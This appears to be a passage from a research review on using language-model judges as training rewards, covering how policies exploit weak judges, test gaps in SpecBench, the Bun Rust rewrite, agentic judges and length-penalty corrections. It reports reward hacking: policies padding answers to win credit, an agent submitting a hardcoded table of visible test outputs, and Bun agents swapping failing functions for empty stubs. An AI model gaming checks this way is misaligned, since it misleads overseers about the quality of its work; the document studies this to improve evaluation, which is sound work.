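Either could happen. For example, a report might have 25 sections, with quality and bias each having a standard deviation of 1 within a section. If quality varies independently from section to section, its standard deviation for the whole report is only 5, because good and bad sections partly offset each other. But if an attempt has a confident tone throughout and the judge overrates it in every section, the bias has a standard deviation of 25, and the limit falls to 0.20. If the better attempts are also better throughout, quality has a standard deviation of 25 too, and the limit stays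 at 0.71.

This arithmetic describes one round of selection, and training repeats that selection many times. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the signal tends to deteriorate. Early in training, high scores mostly go to good work. Later, the policy produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features start to dominate the score. Quality may also stop varying much once every attempt is about as good as the policy can produce. In the example, halving the standard deviation of quality lowers the limit to 0.45, just as doubling the bias does.

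### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, followed this process through complete training runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, and kept the other settings the same. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before training. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

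The panel was again GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers did not use its verdicts in training. Every 25 training steps, they had the current policy answer 300 test questions. The training judge and the panel checked the answers against the same rubrics.

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one check but had not credited at the check before:

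exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits 50 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 20 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit does not count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

With the weak judge, the share of new credits given wrongly rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

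The rates start high partly because the untrained policy met few criteria. In medicine, the panel gave it an average reward of about 0.25, so it met roughly 25 of every 100 criteria. In the test before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 of every 100 criteria and wrongly refused to credit about 7. It would therefore have given about 18 correct credits and 10 wrong ones, so about 36% of its credits would have been wrong before training began.

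Slower learning could produce some of the later rise by itself. Suppose that between two early checks the policy learns to meet 60 new criteria, while the judge reverses its verdict on 40 others and wrongly credits them, so the rate is 40%. If the policy later learns only 20 new criteria between checks and the judge still makes 40 such mistakes, the rate is 67%, even though the policy is exploiting nothing.

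The rewards are better evidence of exploitation. In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy trained on the weak judge rose to about 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising until near the end. Random changes in the weak judge's verdicts would not keep raising its reward, because they should remove about as many credits as they add.

HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained policy scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper puts this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores imply 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, training with the weak judge was better than no training, but stopping around step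 200 would have been better than continuing to step 450.

The Qwen team argues that a more capable policy outgrows a fixed judge, which suggests that larger policies should exploit a weak judge more. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, two and about four and a half times the size of the original. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates, like the original's, started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Within this range, size made little difference to exploitation.

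The panel is also made up of language models, and its advantage over the weak judge is smaller when human experts set the standard. On medical answers that experts had graded, GPT-4o-mini scored a macro-F1 of 76.3, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members and 80.2 for gpt-oss-120b. Experts might therefore have accepted some of the credits that were counted as exploitation. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

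### What the judges wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected from the four runs 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit. GPT-5.4 described what fooled the judge in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A criterion might require an answer to list three symptoms and explain them, for instance, when the answer only listed them. In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the answer had left unsaid, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted something related to the criterion but less exact. One medical criterion required the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge making this kind of mistake might credit an answer that only mentions changes in the blood.

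The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. As training continued, the policy kept using the same kind of trick. It produced more answers that nearly met a criterion, and the judges accepted them.

In each of these cases, the judge failed to notice that something was missing. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in judges of clinical notes. This weakness could matter more in longer work, because a long report has more passages that come close to satisfying a given criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues could not test this because their policies' answers were limited to 2,000 tokens.

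### Longer answers that other judges liked less

During training, medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. The strong-judge medical answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, or from roughly 460 tokens to 1,300. If the weak-judge medical answers started at the same length, they ended at roughly 1,900 tokens, close to the 2,000-token limit that may have stopped them from growing further.

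Even a perfect judge would have encouraged the policy to write more, so this growth does not show that the judges preferred length for its own sake. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults such as false statements. A longer answer can meet more criteria of the first kind. The weak judge's mistakes probably added to this incentive, since answers grew more with it than with the strong judge.

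The policy learned what the rubrics rewarded. After training, it met 42.5% of the criteria on what to include, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the criteria on what to avoid, down slightly from 51.6%.

To test whether the answers had improved overall, the researchers showed the panel pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

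| Quality | Untrained | Trained with strong judge | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better judge would not have prevented this decline, because the rubrics gave little basis for penalising padding or errors. In the selection model, an incomplete rubric biases every judge that follows it in the same way, so a panel using that rubric cannot detect the bias.

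However, the panel's instructions without rubrics were not neutral. The panel had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with 5 meaning one or two wrong claims and 3 meaning three or four. An answer with three times as many claims would score lower even if the same proportion of them were wrong. In a separate analysis of 200 questions, answers that met more of the criteria for things to include contained more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed. The trained model was therefore more long-winded and made more errors per answer, but whether it had become less accurate is less clear. Physicians' overall preferences between the two sets of answers would help settle this.

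The panel also preferred the untrained model on HealthBench questions, but by much less. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller effect is more likely due to answer length, which grew less on these questions (to 1.7 times the original), than to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. The policy had trained on other rubrics, and the panel gave these ratings without any rubric, so that balance should not have affected them.

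The choice of training judge still made a large difference. In GPT-5.4's comparisons of answers without rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Detecting the point at which training stops helping

In the weak-judge runs, the training judge's reward did not indicate when to stop training. Consulting three frontier models at every check would have shown this, but would have been considerably expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal from the policy itself.

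They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. The signal is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token:

Δ = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

Δ is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with access to the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with it. In all four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 training steps of the reward's peak.

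In the weak-judge medical runs at the three model sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a panel reward at most 0.13 points out of 100 below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. These losses are small, so by this measure most of the harm was wasted training rather than a collapse in quality.

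The signal depends on the policy already being able to do well when it sees the rubric, as it could here. In medicine, the untrained model's panel reward was 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. An agent that has to build a large program may know every requirement and still be unable to meet them, so Δ might be less informative there. Δ also cannot detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's answers match the rubric.

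### Web pages that grew longer under static judges

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team compared three judges as sources of reward for writing web pages. Two were static, and the third operated the page in a browser.

That judge works in three stages. A model reads the page's structure and the checklist of requirements, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out the actions and records what happens. The judge then scores the recording and the source code against the checklist. Planning every action in advance costs less than deciding each one after seeing the last result, and it avoids mistakes that build on each other. But it prevents the judge from investigating anything unexpected.

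The policy wrote more and more styling and program code as training with the static judges continued. When it was trained with the interactive judge, its output length stayed stable and it scored higher on tests. The extra code under the static judges therefore did not produce better pages, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting a preference for more code.

The team attributes the difference to the interactive judge's reliance on how the page behaves. The comparison supports this, but the interactive judge also reads the source code, so it could in principle still reward longer code. The higher test scores may also come from better information as well as from less exploitation, because a static judge that cannot detect whether a menu opens gives the policy no reason to make it open.

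The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling, training an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the best of four attempts. The model's score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84. Without a comparison model trained on randomly chosen attempts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judge's choices.

### Training on whole repositories

The same team did make that comparison for whole repositories. A model generated repositories from written specifications, and simple rules removed empty, broken or unfinished attempts, leaving 19,050. The same model then judged these, and the team kept those rated at least 8 out of 10. It trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo separately on the selected attempts, a random sample of equal size, and the full set. The trained models had no network access during testing, so they could not download existing solutions.

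| Training data | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | About 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Selected by the judge | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

The untrained model scored 11.41. Training on the random sample raised this to 21.61, so most of the improvement did not depend on the judge. Training on the judge's selection instead raised it to 23.52, which is 1.91 points higher than the random sample. Training on all the attempts raised it to 24.75, with about twice as much data and more training steps. If computing time is not a constraint, this experiment gives developers no reason to discard the attempts that the judge rejected.

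Even the 1.91-point gain is uncertain. The score of the model trained on all attempts fell by 1.99 points between 300 and 450 steps and then rose by 3.60, even though each score is an average of three test runs. After 150 steps, the model trained on the judge's selection scored lower than the one trained on the random sample. Training each model several times would show whether the final difference is real.

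The method of selection may also have limited the gain. The team kept every repository above a fixed score instead of the best attempts at each task. If the judge scores some kinds of project too generously, a fixed threshold keeps too many of them. It also tends to remove hard tasks, where even the best attempt may score below 8. The same model wrote and judged the repositories, so it may have tended to miss its own mistakes.

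Unlike the Scale AI runs, this experiment involved large outputs, but the judge scored them only once. The trained model never produced new repositories for the same judge to score, so it could not learn what the judge overrates. The experiment tests whether the judge's scores are informative enough to be useful, but not what repeated training on them would do.

### Exploitation and the size of a codebase

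Developers can avoid judges by rewarding an agent for passing tests, but agents exploit tests too. The Qwen team trained an agent to repair software and did not monitor it for shortcuts during training. On three benchmarks, 28.6% of the agent's attempts passed the tests after using a known shortcut, such as looking up the published fix, and another 40.2% passed without a known shortcut.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how a similar gap varies with the size of a program. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. By the rule of ten tokens per line, that is a range of about 15,000 to 1.1 million tokens. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Each agent could run a set of visible tests, which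 checked features one at a time, and revise its program repeatedly. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. The main measure was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the gap grew with the size of the reference program. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. But size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks produced large gaps.

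One run shows how selection by score can discard good work. An agent had to write a C compiler, and an early attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt was a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for every visible test, which the agent had generated with an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure chose it because of its higher visible score.

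Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the features failed when used together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but an honest programmer who tested features one at a time would also leave such faults. More capable models had smaller gaps on average, which suggests that much of the gap comes from limited ability rather than from exploiting the tests.

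Tasks over 25,000 lines also had almost the same number of visible tests as those under 10,000 lines (54 on average, compared with 53), although the programs were about nine times as long. The tests therefore had to cover far more behaviour. Some of the growth in the gap may come from this thinner coverage, which developers can improve by writing more tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

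The gap was smaller for a much larger program, Claude's C Compiler, which has 186,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using an established set of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points for the unsupervised agents that used one of the search procedures. Nearly all the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs it should have rejected, because the tests used during its development checked only that valid programs ran correctly. The medical rubrics had much the same flaw, since they mostly rewarded what an answer contained and rarely penalised what it should have left out.

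SpecBench uses tests instead of a language-model judge, and none of its agents were trained during the experiment. It shows that selecting large programs by an incomplete measure can fail badly within a few hours. A policy in training would undergo the same selection over many tasks and could learn the habits that the selection favours.

### How training on longer work might differ

None of these experiments trains a policy on tasks that take weeks. Each of the Scale AI medical runs made five passes through 12,519 questions, with 16 answers per question on each pass, or about a million answers in all. If each attempt took two weeks, a million attempts would take more than 38,000 years of agent time. Developers will have to train on far fewer attempts at such tasks. That gives the policy fewer chances to learn what the judge overrates, but also fewer chances to learn the task itself, and training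 will have to rely more on each score.

Fewer attempts would offer little protection if policies carry over shortcuts learned on shorter tasks. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that shortcuts learned on one task can generalise to others. The Scale AI policy's answers also became longer on HealthBench questions, which it was not trained on. A policy that learns to cover every possible point in short reports might do the same in long ones, where padding is harder for a person to notice and remove. Developers could test for this by having experts assess a policy's work on much longer tasks before and after training it on short tasks with a weak judge.

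## Whether better-built judges can keep up with weeks of work

A stronger judge model reduced exploitation in the Scale AI runs, but the policy's answers were limited to 2,000 tokens. Developers can also improve a judge without changing the model, by showing it better source material, dividing the grading among several judges, letting it act before it grades, or correcting a known bias. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from work far smaller than what agents now produce.

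### How large the work can be

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best-documented large projects by AI agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents worked at a time for 11 days and added more than a million lines. If all 64 had worked throughout, the total would be nearly two years of agent time.

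At ten tokens per line, a million lines contain about 10 million tokens, which is about 70 times the average input judges received in OSWorld-Pro and about ten times what GPT-4.1 can accept at once. The translation also seems to work well enough for everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, and in July Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it.

Bun was unusually easy to check for its size. The original program showed what each file should do, and Bun's existing test suite of a million individual checks worked whichever language Bun was written in. Most projects that take weeks start without an original program to compare against or a test suite like this.

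### Giving the judge the right source

A judge cannot tell that a report misquotes a document the judge has never seen. To measure how much the document helps, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 166 short answers based on retrieved passages, in which people had marked the errors. They showed or withheld the user's question, the passages and a list of requirements in every combination. They then calculated each item's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the items could be added. The passages raised recall, the share of marked errors the judge found, by 32.2 percentage points. The requirements did not help the judge find more errors, but they reduced wrong flags by 3.59 per error-free answer.

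The figure of 0.322 is less reliable than it looks. The researchers' planned analysis, which also varied the type of judge, estimated the passages' effect at only 0.105, and they calculated 0.322 afterward. The figure also depends on a small language model's decisions about whether each complaint matched a marked error. In a related test on 400 answers, which used a stricter rule based on quoted text, the judge had 95% recall without the passages and 92% with them, because without them it quoted so much of each answer as faulty.

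Better evidence comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, which needed no matching. Averaged over the two kinds of claim, three judges were 56.5% to 58.7% accurate without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% accurate with it.

Mixing 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents in with the right passages lowered the judge's recall by only 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right passages with passages from another question did more damage, raising wrong flags per error-free answer from 7.5 to 20.9, compared with 12.4 when the judge had no passages at all. When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall but raised slightly more wrong flags.

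This is encouraging for long work, because a search tool could pick out a small part of a large source for the judge. But if three sentences made up 11% of a source, the sources were probably only a few dozen sentences long. A judge that needs 1,000 tokens of evidence from a 10-million-token codebase has to find one part in 10,000. On summaries of longer documents, showing the judge the source raised its accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use a source that long.

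Showing a judge an example of good work can make it less accurate, even when it also has the source. On news summaries, the judge's accuracy was 76.9% with the article and 61.8% when it also received a correct human-written summary. It started flagging true sentences, probably because the human summary had left those facts out. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. But a project that takes weeks usually has many acceptable results, so showing the judge a finished example could make it reject sound work that takes a different approach.

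Kumar and colleagues had models revise their responses after reading the judge's complaints, and a program checked how many of the user's constraints each response met. The responses met 84% of constraints at first. This fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that had seen only the response, and rose to 88% after feedback from one that had also seen the instructions. Simply telling the models to revise gave 87%. In a test with three rounds of revision, feedback from the judge without the instructions lowered the share every round, from 85.1% to 68.3% overall. A judge without the right source can therefore make responses worse when a model acts on its verdicts. The study did not train a model on the verdicts, and how much a source would reduce exploitation during training is still unknown.

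### Dividing the work

Domhan and Zhu's judges marked a steadier number of errors when each prompt asked about one sentence. But most translation errors lie within a sentence, while many faults in a program involve several files. Suppose one file returns a delay in seconds and another treats the number as milliseconds. Either file could be correct by itself, so a judge that reads them separately has no reason to mark an error in either.

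A judge could look for such faults by reading every pair of files. With n files, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

so 500 files make 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs. If each file has 2,000 tokens, reading every file once takes 1 million tokens, while reading every pair takes 499 million because each file belongs to 499 pairs. Bun's original 1,448 files make 1,047,628 pairs, which would take about 7.7 billion tokens to read. Some faults also need three files to show up, and 500 files make 20.7 million groups of three.

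False alarms also increase with the size of the project. A judge that compares every pair of files and wrongly flags one sound pair in a thousand would raise about 125 false alarms on 500 sound files. Checking files one at a time is also a problem if every file must pass for the project to pass. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of sound files would pass a project of 500 sound files less than 1% of the time.

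Most pairs of files are unrelated, so a developer can use a program to list which files refer to which and have the judge check only those links. If each of the 500 files refers to ten others, the judge has 5,000 links to check, and that number grows in proportion to the number of files rather than its square. The list misses files that affect each other without a direct reference, such as two that write to the same database table.

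Reports have no such list of links. A judge could summarise the claims in each section and compare the summaries, but it would miss any contradiction that depends on a detail the summaries left out. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, asking a judge to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

Bun is a large-scale example of divided checking. After one agent translated a file, two others reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers could not see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught some subtle faults, including code that compiled but freed memory while a library was still using it.

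At least two reviewers had checked every line of the first draft, yet Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet". When the agents untangled circular dependencies in the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. One wrong definition can cause many errors, so the reviewers had not necessarily missed 16,000 separate faults. Sumner had also told the agents not to run the compiler while writing the draft, because it was slow. But approval of every part was clearly poor evidence that the whole program would run.

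The compiler and the tests were much better at finding these problems, and agents worked through the errors they reported. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first run of the full test suite on Bun's test servers.

When told to make every part compile, the agents also replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours. The Qwen team recommends similar updating, but in this case a person was supervising the process and changing the instructions.

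None of this work tests part-by-part verdicts as a training reward. A policy rewarded separately for each file gains no reward for making the files work together. Even without such training, SpecBench's agents wrote features that each passed their own tests but failed when combined. Developers who reward each part separately would therefore also need to reward how the whole program behaves.

### Letting the judge act

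Running a program can reveal faults between files without a judge having to read every pair. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read the record of an agent's run with judges that could also investigate. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs, covering web research, files, databases, and office documents. For all tasks except web research, the researchers replayed each agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the files, database, or document in the state the agent had left them.

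Letting the models act raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best static judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so acting can make up for much of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. Only DeepSeek beat Gemini's score, although Shi and colleagues say that their agentic judges consistently beat the best static ones.

F1 combines two kinds of error that matter differently in training. The table separates them for four kinds of task.

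| Judge | Task | Failed runs passed, static | Failed runs passed, agentic | Successful runs rejected, static | Successful runs rejected, agentic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | Files | 42% | 38% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | Databases | 46% | 35% | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | Spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | Slides | 14% | 16% | 67% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
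| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Slides | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |

Acting mainly stopped the judges from rejecting good work on files and slides. DeepSeek still passed about half of the failed runs on files and more than half of those on databases. A developer who used it as the judge for rejection sampling would train the policy on many failures.

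Shi and colleagues tried four more models on three kinds of task, and letting the models act improved 11 of the 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The gains are smaller than early work suggested. According to Yu, the first study of an agentic judge used 55 coding tasks, and in one comparison the judge disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a static judge.

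Lack of access to evidence explains few of the remaining errors. In about 56% of the runs on files that DeepSeek misjudged, it had misread what its tools returned. In about 37%, it had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, an agent had to find a bug in a machine-learning program in which one layer was set to take the wrong number of inputs. The agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and analysed the agent's change at length, but it never checked the faulty layer.

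In another task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but left one copy of each behind. The judge found those copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's reading as "defensible". The Qwen team's repository judge made similar excuses until a new prompt prohibited them.

Allowing the judge more interaction steps generally helped, especially when it had previously been allowed only a few. Increasing its reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

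Acting becomes more expensive as the work grows, because each attempt needs its own copy of the program and the environment it runs in. Shi and colleagues tested only two judges on the full benchmark because of the cost, and they ran each office task on a separate cloud machine. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the tests' memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. In GRPO with 16 attempts per task, developers would have to run such tests on 16 versions of the program.

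AJ-Bench measured judges on a fixed set of runs. The Qwen team did train a policy with its interactive judge, but on web pages. The judge could test those with a short list of clicks planned in advance. A large program has far more combinations of features to test, and a policy in training could learn which combinations the judge tends to skip.

### Correcting a known bias

Developers can also keep the judge as it is and adjust its score. If it overrates long answers, for example, they can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this in training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on everyday prompts, with a reward model as the judge and

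adjusted reward = judge's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs a score 4 points higher to earn the same reward. The researchers trained four models at each setting of λ (0, 4 and 8).

The penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

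Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction reduces the reward for one feature the judge overrates, the policy shifts to another that the judge also overrates. The researchers cite evidence that reward models prefer confident answers, which already encourages the policy to drop expressions of doubt. A length penalty adds to that pressure because those expressions make answers longer. The penalty may also have harmed accuracy more directly, by discouraging the policy from working through a question before answering it. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who checked only answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

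A fixed test set can easily miss that a judge overrates confidence. If few of the test answers are overconfident, the judge will make few mistakes on them, but the trained policy may then produce such answers all the time. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem applies to any measure calculated only on a fixed set of answers, even one that uses their true quality. They construct cases that differ only in the policy developers start with. All such measures are identical across these cases, yet the same correction improves the trained policy in one case and makes it worse in another.

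To tell these cases apart, developers have to compare a policy trained with the corrected judge and one trained with the original:

Δ = average after training with the corrected judge − average after training with the original judge

They need Δ for true quality and for every other feature the judge might overrate. In this experiment, Δ was +0.04 for confidence and −15 percentage points for accuracy on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting such biases, and none reported all of these measurements. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better results from the policy but did not measure enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality.

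The researchers also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Fein and colleagues had warned about this difference in their earlier work on length.

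All of these answers were short. A research report or codebase has many more features that a judge might overrate, such as citations, headings, comments and the number of tests. Even a careful comparison covers only the features developers think to measure. The comparison also becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. Developers can save money by having both versions of the judge choose from the same attempts instead of training two policies, but if each attempt takes two weeks, 16 attempts at one task still take 32 weeks of agent time.
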